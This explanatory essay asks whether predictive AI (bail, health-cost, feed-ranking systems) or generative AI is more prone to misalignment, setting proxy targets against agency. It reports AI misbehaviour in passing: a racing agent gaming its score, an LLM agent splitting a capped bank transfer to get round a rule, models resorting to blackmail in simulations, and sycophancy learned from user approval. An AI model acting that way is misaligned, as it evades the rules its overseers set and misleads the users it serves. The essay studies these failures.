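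Developers built the Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool, from 1.5 million cases, but some courts use it in places where violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. Suppose 5% of defendants in the original data commit a violent crime, and 20% of those with a certain score do. Where the overall rate is 0.5%, the same score would mean a risk of about 2%. A court that kept the old threshold would jail people who were much less dangerous than it thought.

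Epic, a large American health-software company, made the sepsis tool and claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that the tool ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Outside researchers measured 0.63. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) adds that the tool missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. Epic later stopped selling this version.

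Unequal performance can occur even when a score means the same thing for everyone. Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 100 people, and in each group 60% of the people it flags and 20% of those it doesn't flag go on to reoffend. If the tool flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second, it wrongly flags 20 of the first group's 60 non-reoffenders (33%) and 8 of the second group's 72 (11%). When groups reoffend at different rates, no tool can equalize both the meaning of a score and the rate of false alarms unless it predicts perfectly. ProPublica found that the rate of false alarms from COMPAS was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. People can reasonably call this disparity unjust, but it can arise without the model having learned the wrong objective. The Dutch scandal was also largely a failure of procedure. The authorities wrongly accused about 30,000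 parents of welfare fraud, often based on incorrect data, and the parents had no effective way to appeal.

The evidence for the seven flaws is uneven. Wang and colleagues assess eight systems for each flaw and have concrete evidence for 22 of the 56 combinations. Twelve of those 22 concern two systems, COMPAS and a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania. The evidence for the other 34 is partial or circumstantial, and there is no concrete evidence against one of the systems, a life-insurance tool. Wang and colleagues attribute the gaps to secretive developers and a lack of research, which is plausible. But the gaps mean that their claim about the whole category rests more on how such systems are built than on measured failures. They conclude that institutions should treat these systems as illegitimate until the developers show how the systems avoid the flaws.

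### Whether people predict any better

In *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht objects that Narayanan and Kapoor hold predictive AI to a standard that nobody meets. Somebody has to decide who gets parole or a hospital bed, and humans are inconsistent, biased and hard to correct. When researchers found racial bias in the health-cost algorithm, they could reformulate it, but Inzlicht doubts that anyone could correct a biased doctor in the same way.

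A large body of research supports the comparison. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) traces this research to the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who studied parole in Illinois in the 1920s. Burgess gave each prisoner one point for each of 21 favorable factors, such as having held a job, and added up the points. When his method predicted that a man would succeed on parole, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. When it predicted failure, it was right 51% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while Burgess's method gave a prediction for everyone.

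The psychologist Paul Meehl collected more such studies in a 1954 book and concluded that statistical rules were seldom worse than expert judgment and often better. Two later reviews had similar results. In 2000, Grove and colleagues compared the two methods on 136 predictions. Formulas were more accurate by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two methods were about equal in 48%, and the experts were clearly better in under 6%. In 2006, Ægisdóttir and colleagues examined 48 predictions. Statistical methods were more accurate in 52%, the two were about equal in 38%, and the experts were more accurate in 10%.

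Recht thinks this result is close to a mathematical necessity. Let S(p,y) be the penalty for predicting p when the outcome is y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Group people by their recorded data, x. If n_x of the N people have data x, and the event happens to a fraction q_x of them, the average penalty is

Σ (n_x/N) × [q_x S(p(x),1) + (1 − q_x) S(p(x),0)]

where the sum runs over all values of x. The only fact about the people in each bracket is q_x, so the best prediction for a group depends only on how often the event happens in that group. Suppose 30% of parolees with identical files reoffend, and the penalty is (p − y)². Predicting 30% for all of them gives an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. A psychiatrist who gives half of them 10% and the other half 50%, on a hunch unrelated to what they go on to do, averages 0.25.

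The psychiatrist can do better only by knowing something that the file leaves out. In Meehl's example, a professor who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays has a broken leg this week. Meehl proposed counting how often such exceptions turn out to be right. In one study that Narayanan cites, most judges did not improve on an algorithm when they overruled it, but 10% did, apparently because they had information it lacked.

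This is a strong reply to the claim in *AI Snake Oil* that predictive AI "often does not work at all", but a much weaker defense of particular products. Burgess's method was simple addition, and Inzlicht's example is a scoring rule for graduate admissions that needs only pencil and paper. Wang and colleagues point to research in which a model with two inputs predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. The old studies therefore support a short checklist at least as well as a commercial product, and a court can read a checklist. The studies also don't establish the accuracy of a video-interview score that nobody outside the company has tested.

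Recht adds that the contest favors statistics because the questions have only a few possible answers, both sides get data that a machine can read, and they are judged on their average performance. The formula also works only if the future resembles the past, and Recht notes that medical risk scores may go unchanged for decades even though they lose their accuracy within years.

More accurate predictions also don't guarantee better results. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University in which advising based on student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. But a study of Wisconsin's system for identifying likely school dropouts suggested that it had little or no effect. In a simulation of bail decisions, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9%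 fewer people without increasing crime. Narayanan does not dispute the calculation, but replies that it does not settle how much risk justifies jailing someone. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail, and inferred from the answers that even a short detention does grave harm. They concluded that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it.

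The two sides are closer on lotteries than Inzlicht's reply suggests. Inzlicht describes a parole board drawing names from a hat, but concedes in a footnote that Narayanan and Kapoor would include some selection before the draw. Wang and colleagues propose lotteries for scarce places and grants among applicants who meet a minimum standard, and say that lotteries may not suit bail decisions.

### Amount of harm and proneness to misalignment

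Even if predictive AI does more harm today, it might not be more prone to misalignment. Suppose predictive systems made 10 million decisions about people each year and misalignment caused errors in 1% of them, while generative systems made 100,000 and misalignment caused errors in 10%. The predictive systems would make 100,000 bad decisions and the generative systems 10,000, even though each generative decision would be ten times as likely to go wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns total harm, which depends heavily on how many institutions use a system and what they use it for.

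Much of the harm Narayanan and Kapoor describe also isn't misalignment. A hiring tool that works like "an elaborate random-number generator", as Narayanan put it, is incompetent, and misalignment requires competence. Other systems do harm by working as intended. The insurer Allstate wanted to use AI to set car insurance prices in Maryland so that it would earn more without losing too many customers. The software found customers who would pay more, as Allstate wanted, and the result was steep increases that fell disproportionately on people over 62. Narayanan and Kapoor call this morally reprehensible, and Maryland refused to allow it.

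Narayanan and Kapoor also do not claim that predictive AI is especially prone to misalignment. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, treats misalignment as a separate subject, alongside accidents, arms races and misuse, and describes catastrophic misalignment as "(by far) the most speculative" of these risks. Catastrophic misalignment is a much narrower category than misalignment in general, so their skepticism about it does not extend to ordinary cases, such as a bail tool aimed at the wrong target.

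Changing the form of the output would remove few of the seven flaws. If a chatbot had written a paragraph recommending discharge after 17 days, and the insurer had acted on it in the same way, the patient would have been no better off. Liu and colleagues, including Narayanan and Kapoor, say their analysis of automated decisions applies whether the predictions come from older methods or from generative AI. The flaw that is most clearly misalignment, a target that differs from the aim, is just as possible in a text generator. A developer who trains a chatbot to win users' approval makes the same kind of substitution as one who trains a bail tool to predict arrests.

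## The view that agency, not output, sets the risk

Some researchers doubt that the form of a system's output matters much, because a bail tool and a chatbot can have the same flaw. They think the danger depends on how far a system pursues an objective by means it chooses itself. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) calls this property agency. On this account, a system that only ranks posts can have much more agency than one that generates pictures.

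### The four characteristics

Chan and colleagues identify four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is how far the system can reach a goal without anyone specifying how.
- Directness of impact is how far its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- Goal-directedness is how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
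- Long-term planning is how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions extend into the future.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. A researcher using a search engine has to type the queries, read the papers, follow up the bibliographies and take notes, whereas a more agentic system does all of this when given only the topic. Many designs lie between the two, such as one that runs the searches but lets the researcher choose the papers. Because philosophers, sociologists and computer scientists also define agency in very different ways, Chan and colleagues treat it as a matter of degree instead of offering a yes-or-no definition. By calling a system agentic, they don't mean that it is conscious or morally responsible, and they hold its developers accountable for what it does.

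Chan and colleagues also separate agency from autonomy, which they treat mostly as directness of impact. They call many factory robots autonomous but not agents, because the robots run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making. Conversely, a coding agent that needs approval for every command has little autonomy, even though it chooses its own approach and plans many steps ahead.

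Three of the characteristics could make misalignment more likely. Chan and colleagues describe a program trained to maximize its score in a boat-racing game, which left the course and drove in circles because that earned more points than finishing the race. The program was free to choose its route (underspecification) and favored whichever one scored highest (goal-directedness). A system capable of long-term planning might also seek money and influence without being told to, because they are useful for almost any goal. Chan and colleagues cite early evidence that reinforcement learning made a language model more likely to express such aims, but they caution that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

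Directness of impact is different because it affects how much damage a misaligned system can do, without making the system's objective any worse. When a system acts directly, its actions don't pass through a person who might notice the problem.

However, a system can be misaligned without agency. A bail tool that predicts arrests instead of crimes does not plan or choose anything, but it is misaligned because its developers gave it the wrong target. Changing its level of agency would not change that target.

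### Six systems compared

The table below rates six systems on the four characteristics. The ratings are illustrative and do not come from Chan and colleagues. They assume that the feed ranker's training rewards long-term engagement, that the chatbot has no tools, and that the coding agent can run commands without approval.

| System (output) | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning |
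|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent (text and code) | High: receives a bug report and decides what to change | High: edits files and runs commands | High: works until the tests pass | High: each step depends on earlier ones |
| Feed ranker trained by reinforcement learning (ranking) | Medium: finds its own ways to hold attention, but can only reorder existing posts | High: nobody checks a feed before it appears | High: training rewards engagement | High: training counts engagement on later visits |
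| Chatbot (text) | High: can work from a one-line request | Medium: replies reach the user unchecked, but further effects depend on the user | Medium: training rewards answers that raters like | Medium: can plan a long answer, but then waits for the user |
| Spam filter (probability) | Low: does one fixed calculation | High: moves mail without asking | Low: training only matches past labels | Low: treats each email separately |
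| Credit score (number) | Low: does one fixed calculation | Medium: some lenders use an automatic cutoff, others let staff decide | Low: training only matches past defaults | Medium: forecasts years ahead, but plans nothing |
| Image generator (image) | Medium: a short prompt leaves most of the picture open | Low: a picture does little until someone uses it | Low: training only matches existing pictures | Low: makes each picture separately |

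If low counts as 0, medium as 1 and high as 2, the coding agent scores 8, the feed ranker 7, the chatbot 5, the spam filter and credit score 2 each, and the image generator 1. The highest- and lowest-scoring systems are both generative and the second-highest is predictive, so no one could place a system in this order knowing only that it is generative.

Some of the ratings depend on how one reads the definitions. A spam filter is also trained to achieve a measurable objective, a low error rate, so a literal reader might rate it high on goal-directedness. The table counts only objectives that concern what happens after the output. If all six systems were rated high on goal-directedness, the order would stay the same. Details of training could change the order more. Chan and colleagues cite experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which even simple predictors had an incentive to shift users'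 interests.

### How output form could matter through agency

Despite the table, output form may still matter, because text and code can serve as actions. A line of code can delete a database if software runs it. A credit score of 640 has no effect until someone writes a rule that turns it into a decision, and that rule limits the possible outcomes. With a single cutoff, the only outcomes are approval and refusal. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about 10⁴⁷⁰ different sequences of 100 tokens, and some of those are commands that its developers never considered.

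This makes a text generator easy to turn into an agent. Chan and colleagues note that developers train language models only to predict the next token but can then connect them to other software, as OpenAI did when it gave ChatGPT plug-ins for email and web browsing. The same output can then do harm with or without a person acting on it. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, for example by running malicious code, while an agent can hack a website itself.

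Engineers can also build agents around predictors, as LawZero's researchers warn, but they have to add a program that chooses the actions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes PlaNet, an agent with one model that predicts what will happen after an action and another that predicts the reward. The program generates many possible action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and favors those with the highest predicted reward. Ngo and colleagues add that better predictions can make such an agent more dangerous, because if its reward model is biased, a more accurate model of the world helps it plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

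Output form may influence agency, which influences risk. Suppose 20% of highly agentic systems and 2% of other systems are misaligned, regardless of what they produce. If 40% of generative systems and 10% of predictive ones are highly agentic, then 9.2% of generative systems and 3.8% of predictive ones are misaligned. A regulator who knew only the output form should inspect the generative systems first, but would learn nothing more about the risk from output form if they already knew how agentic each system was.

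Unlike removing the stain from a smoker's yellow fingers, making an agent choose from a short list instead of writing its own commands would lower the risk, because the agent would lose most of its possible actions. Taking away its tools could also lower the risk, and its users would still get text.

Output form might also have an effect that doesn't depend on agency. Ngo and colleagues argue that the right reward becomes harder to specify as outputs become more complex, and that people will struggle to evaluate long documents or code with hidden vulnerabilities. If so, even a chatbot without tools might be more prone to misalignment than a classifier. But their list of outputs that are hard to evaluate also includes long-term predictions, and a long-term prediction can be a single number. The three possibilities lead to different expectations:

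| Comparison | Output form is irrelevant | It matters only through agency | It also has its own effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical generative and predictive systems | No difference due to output form | More misalignment in generative systems | More misalignment in generative systems |
| Generative and predictive systems with equal agency | No difference | No difference | More misalignment in generative systems |
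| An agent before and after it is limited to scoring a fixed list of actions | No change | Less misalignment after | Less misalignment after |

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested the link between agency and rule-breaking. They gave two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, requests to transfer money in a simulated bank. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger sum to get around the cap. Each model received the same requests with and without a tool for making transfers. In one example, a model refused in text to send $2,000, but with the tool it sent $1,000 twice.

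Without the tool, Llama never gave an answer that broke the rules. With it, Llama made or attempted prohibited transfers in 63% of ordinary cases and 85% of cases with an ambiguous request. With the tool, Mistral broke the rules in 76% of ambiguous cases but in none of the ordinary ones. When the request described an emergency, Mistral broke them 18% of the time with or without the tool. The paper's abstract describes both models as perfectly compliant in text, which is wrong for Mistral.

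The comparison is also imperfect because a violation meant bad advice in one condition and a prohibited transfer in the other. Some violations may have been mistakes by weak models, though splitting the payment looks more like evading the rule. Neither condition included a system that only returned scores, so the experiment can't show whether the form of a system's output affects its agency.

Systems with the same level of agency can also differ in risk. Anthropic found that leading models sometimes resorted to harmful actions, such as blackmail, in simulated scenarios. It later reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, which suggests that better training can make a model safer without reducing its freedom to act. However, Anthropic still found other concerning behavior in newer simulations.

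### Attempts to measure agency

Chan and colleagues called for measures of agency so that researchers could study when agency causes harm and when it is only correlated with harm. Several such measures now exist. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) used the four characteristics to choose products for its catalog of agents. For the next edition, Staufer and colleagues adopted more concrete requirements, including the ability to change things on a computer and to make at least three tool calls without help.

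They also rated autonomy on a five-level scale, from a user who directs everything to one who only watches. ChatGPT Agent's interface alone covers most of that range, from answering questions (level 1) to acting on websites by itself (level 4). So even the label "chatbot" is too broad to show how agentic a system is.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four scales from 0 to 5. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters:

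| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car has the highest autonomy and efficacy, although it is not a typical predictive or generative system. AlphaGo is as autonomous as Claude but can affect only a game. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the same model can have a very different profile once developers add tools or memory.

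Other measures concern what agents could do or what they do in practice. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) proposes rating a system by inspecting its code, without running it. The research group METR estimates how difficult a task a model can complete alone, measuring difficulty by how long the task would take a person. By early 2026, it estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours about half the time.

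Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before stopping. Half of turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand exceeded 45 minutes. The figures aren't directly comparable with METR's, because a model may need much less time than a person for the same task. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that users give models less independence than the models could handle.

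The company also had Claude rate almost a million tool calls from 1 to 10, both for autonomy and for the harm that could result if something went wrong. Routine checks on computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. These are a model's estimates, and some of the actions may have been simulated, but they illustrate why autonomy alone is a poor guide to potential harm.

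Which of two systems scores higher on agency can even depend on when someone measures them. In *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, Presgraves (2026) rated Claude Code above ChatGPT during a task (2.29 against 1.57 out of 5) but below it between tasks (0.57 against 0.86), when ChatGPT can do some scheduled research overnight. The evidence is weak, because Presgraves was the only rater and gave the highest scores to a system he had built.

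None of these projects rated a credit-scoring model or a spam filter alongside a chatbot. The projects were designed mainly for agents and assistants, so they can't yet show whether predictive systems are less agentic on average.

### What incident records can show

Two of the largest AI incident databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, cover many kinds of AI and had 3,754 records between them in June 2026, including some duplicates. Recent studies of such incidents have each looked at only part of the field. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) selected 695 incidents involving agents, and *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) covers only generative systems. Neither compares generative systems with predictive ones, so neither offers a more direct test.

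*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 events involving AI agents. It leaves out classifiers that rank people or decide eligibility, so it can't provide that comparison either. It does record autonomy, and at first glance the results strongly support the agency view. Among the 336 cases in which a generative system acted, real harm occurred in 8% of cases with assistants, 8% where a person had to approve actions, 24% with semi-autonomous systems and 54% with fully autonomous ones.

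Kumar and colleagues warn against reading this as an effect of autonomy, because the cases came to light in different ways. Of the 83 cases involving assistants, 76 were responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities or attacks demonstrated by researchers, and these almost never involve real harm. Only 26 of the 59 fully autonomous cases were of this kind. Among failures without an attacker, harm occurred in all 4 cases involving assistants, 16 of 17 involving semi-autonomous systems and 13 of 16 involving fully autonomous ones. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the whole registry for how cases came to light, the four shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no steady rise. Some of the groups are too small for the adjusted figures to be reliable.

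Researchers could sort the cases in the general incident databases by output form and agency, and separate misalignment from error and misuse. Even a clear pattern would describe only the reported cases. To turn the counts into rates, researchers would also need to know how many systems of each kind were running and how often people used them, which incident reports don't include.

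## Proxy targets in risk scores and ranked feeds

Incident records can't show whether predictive systems are as likely as generative ones to pursue the wrong objective. However, researchers have studied a few predictive systems closely enough to see how the outcome developers trained them to predict differed from what people wanted. The best-documented case is the health-cost algorithm that American hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care.

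### A health score that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. The programs are expensive, so health systems use software to decide who gets a place. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose risk scores were in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile.

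The software used a year of insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost the next year. Its developers treated cost as a proxy for need, because sicker people generally cost more to treat, and they left race out of the inputs. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year on average than white patients' care. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including discrimination, distrust of doctors, and trouble getting transportation or time away from work. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

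The software predicted cost well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. A developer who compared predicted costs with actual ones would have found almost nothing wrong. This was a case of misalignment rather than plain error, because the difference in spending was real and a more accurate cost model would have had the same bias.

To estimate the distortion, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally sick. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

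They also tested what would happen if the developers had chosen a different target. They trained three new models in the same way on the same data, changing only what each one predicted, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
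| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share. All three models return a score, so output form cannot explain the difference.

The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers switched to a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

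Doctors had corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled in the program. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illness at each score level would have made it 26.9%.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) explains why ordinary testing misses such flaws. Developers often test a model against the same proxy they trained it on, so it can score well while predicting the wrong thing. St. George's Medical School, for example, trained an admissions algorithm on its own past decisions, and the algorithm learned to screen out women and racial minorities. Britain's welfare department wanted to detect fraud, but its proxy was any inaccuracy in a claim, which included honest mistakes.

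Coston proposes a test in which an evaluator names an outcome the model should not predict, such as an applicant's race, and checks whether the model predicts it less well than it predicts legitimate measures of success. In an admissions example, the model passed for gender, but the test could not establish the same for race. The test would have exposed the problem with the health score only if someone had already thought to name cost as the wrong outcome.

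### How a feed turns predictions into a ranking

A social media feed needs an extra step, because it combines many predictions about each post. X (2026) describes how its "For You" feed does this. A model predicts the probability that a user will take each of 15 actions, including liking a post, replying, clicking, lingering over it and reporting it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

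score = Σ weight × P(action)

Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed, after adjustments such as one that stops a single author from dominating. Actions like blocking and reporting have negative weights. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model made by the AI company xAI. It is another predictive system built with generative technology.

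X's description does not give the weights, but the company published a set in 2023, when it was still called Twitter. PostEverywhere, a software vendor, lists some of them. The table applies four of these weights to two invented posts, a recipe and a political insult:

| Action | Weight | Chance for the recipe | Chance for the insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 2% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 5% |
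| Open the conversation and stay two minutes | 10 | 2% | 3% |
| Report | −369 | 0% | 0.1% |
| **Score** | | **0.385** | **0.616** |

Users are five times as likely to like the recipe, but the insult ranks higher because it provokes replies. If the chance of a report doubled to 0.2%, the insult's score would fall to 0.247 and the recipe would rank first. Every prediction could be accurate in both cases, so the order depends on how the company values each action. An earlier version of the weights favored replies even more, counting one reply as much as 27 reposts, according to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*.

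Narayanan reviewed the 2023 formula in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*. He was glad that Twitter did not seem to predict whether people would pause over a tweet while scrolling, because people can't help staring at trashy posts that they would never share. X's 2026 list does include lingering, but outsiders can't easily tell how much it matters. The computer scientist John Thickstun called the published code "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

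### Two ways engagement can mislead

Clicks don't always show what people want, although companies could defend these formulas by saying they do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show when that defense fails. The user in the model has an impulsive side and a deliberate side, like someone who keeps eating potato chips while hoping the host will take the bowl away. The deliberate side's preferences count as what the user really wants.

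The user looks at one item after another. After each item there is a probability q that the user still wants more, so the session the user wants lasts 1/(1−q) items on average. Each of these items is worth v to the user, minus 1 for the time it takes up. Once the user has had enough, the impulsive side may keep scrolling, with probability p after each item. This adds p/(1−p) items on average, which are worth nothing and still cost 1 each. Therefore:

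expected items viewed = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

expected benefit = (v−1)/(1−q) − p/(1−p)

The platform can observe the first quantity but not the second. Some invented numbers show how the two can separate:

| Feed | p | q | v | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| More compulsive | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Padded | 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 10 | 5 |
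| Better | 0 | 0.9 | 3 | 10 | 20 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content differs from the most useful, the engaging content is either more compulsive, like the second feed, or holds the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item, like the third, or both. Their example of content like the third feed is a long series of instructional videos when a short one would have been enough.

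The padded feed and the better feed both keep the user for 10 items, so a company that measured only the length of visits could not tell them apart, even though the better feed is worth four times as much to the user. Engagement can also rise steadily and then collapse. If p in the second feed rose to 0.92, the average benefit of a visit would be −1.5, and a user who foresaw this would quit altogether.

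The platform in this model aims only to benefit its users, but it can fail to do so because it has to infer what they want from what they do. However, Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximizing engagement works well when little of the content is compulsive and all of it has similar value. Whether a real feed meets those conditions has to be tested empirically.

### What Twitter's ranking showed people

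In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested Twitter's engagement ranking with 806 users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking chose for each person. For comparison, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order. The researchers had published their hypotheses and analysis methods in advance.

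Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward people on the other political side, by 0.24. If the anger ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. The ranked tweets also made readers angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations, and made them feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17.

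Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking. But when the researchers also asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like these, participants rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than tweets in chronological order, and rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower.

In a further analysis, Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's tweets by these answers and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry and hostile than Twitter's. But almost all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter's ranking had already picked half of them. A platform could choose from a much larger pool, which might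 include more civil posts from political opponents.

The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit measured only their immediate reactions. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 study of Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues, which followed users for up to three months and found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on political polarization. That study could not detect whether rankings change what people choose to post, so the long-term effect remains uncertain.

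Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Each participant spent a minute with a mock feed of eight posts, then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they would like in an ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but they did not engage more with such posts than with posts from low-quality sources.

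The participants later built a news feed for a fictional person. On average, their feeds resembled an engagement ranking less than random feeds did. They were also about as politically varied as the engagement ranking, which is more encouraging than the results of re-sorting tweets. But the researchers deliberately supplied a mixed set of 15 posts, and people may choose more responsibly for someone else than for themselves. Kim and colleagues also excluded four people who showed no gap between what they wanted and what they engaged with, so the study can't show how common the gap is.

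Clicks are an even weaker guide to value because they depend on where a post appears. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) tested this in a randomized experiment that showed 585 people altered screenshots of a Reddit feed. It reports that moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place cut the odds of engagement by about 40%. If half the users would engage with a post at the top, about 38% would do so further down. Yet people did not consider a post any less relevant, trustworthy or well made when it appeared lower. The number of upvotes and comments had no significant effect on engagement or on opinions of the post.

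### The same failure in chatbots

Chatbots trained on user approval have the same problem. Users usually approve of accurate answers, just as sick patients usually cost more to treat. But when a user is wrong and would rather hear agreement, an inaccurate answer gets the approval, and training on that approval produces sycophancy.

| System | What its developers want | What they measure | Where the two separate |
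|---|---|---|---|
| Health score | Patients who need care | Cost of care | Patients who get less care than they need |
| Ranked feed | Posts worth reading | Clicks, replies and viewing time | Posts that provoke a reaction but that people don't value |
| Chatbot | Accurate, helpful answers | Approval from users or raters | Users who prefer agreement to correction |

The proxy affects these systems at different stages. The health model only forecasts costs, and the harm comes when a hospital selects the patients with the highest scores. X's model forecasts actions, and a separate step sorts the posts. In a chatbot, training changes the model until it produces answers that people approve of. A chatbot can also invent a compliment for a particular user, while a conventional feed can only choose from existing posts.

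People who post on a platform can write new material to suit its ranking. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete for recommendations. They can improve the quality of their work or use tricks such as clickbait, which raise engagement with less effort but make the content worse for users. Too many tricks drive users away, so creators who use more of them also have to offer more quality. The paper finds the same association in Twitter data. In the model, users can end up worse off than if the platform had recommended acceptable posts at random. The creators game the ranking from outside, as spammers game a filter, but they do it because the platform rewards engagement.

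### Whether the designers are to blame

Someone might object that AI isn't at fault in any of this, and that "misalignment" is just a technical name for a bad decision by people. The health software predicted cost because its developers chose that target, and most of the bias disappeared when they chose a different one.

People are responsible for such choices, but a system can be misaligned even when it is clear who is to blame, because the definition compares what the system does with what its designers or users intended. The objection is stronger when the designers got what they wanted. Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable target in one respect, because the care programs were partly meant to save money. If saving money had been the only aim, the score would have done what its designers wanted and been unfair to patients, like Allstate's pricing software. But the score's stated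 purpose was to identify complex health needs, and the manufacturer helped to change the target after learning of the bias, which suggests that it had not intended the result.

There may also be no perfect target. Counting chronic conditions is better than counting dollars but is still a proxy, because health has no single precise measure. Even the benevolent platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model can't observe how much its users benefit. Asking people what they want helps, but chatbot developers already do something similar when they collect ratings, and sycophancy is one of the results. The re-sorted Twitter feeds had a comparable flaw, because they removed attacks on the reader's side and kept attacks on the other side.

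*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) explores another target, ranking posts from people's Twitter feeds by the values those people hold. In one experiment, 141 participants compared such a feed with Twitter's engagement ranking and chose the one that contained more of a particular value. This tests whether people can recognize the new target, but not whether a feed built around it is better for them.

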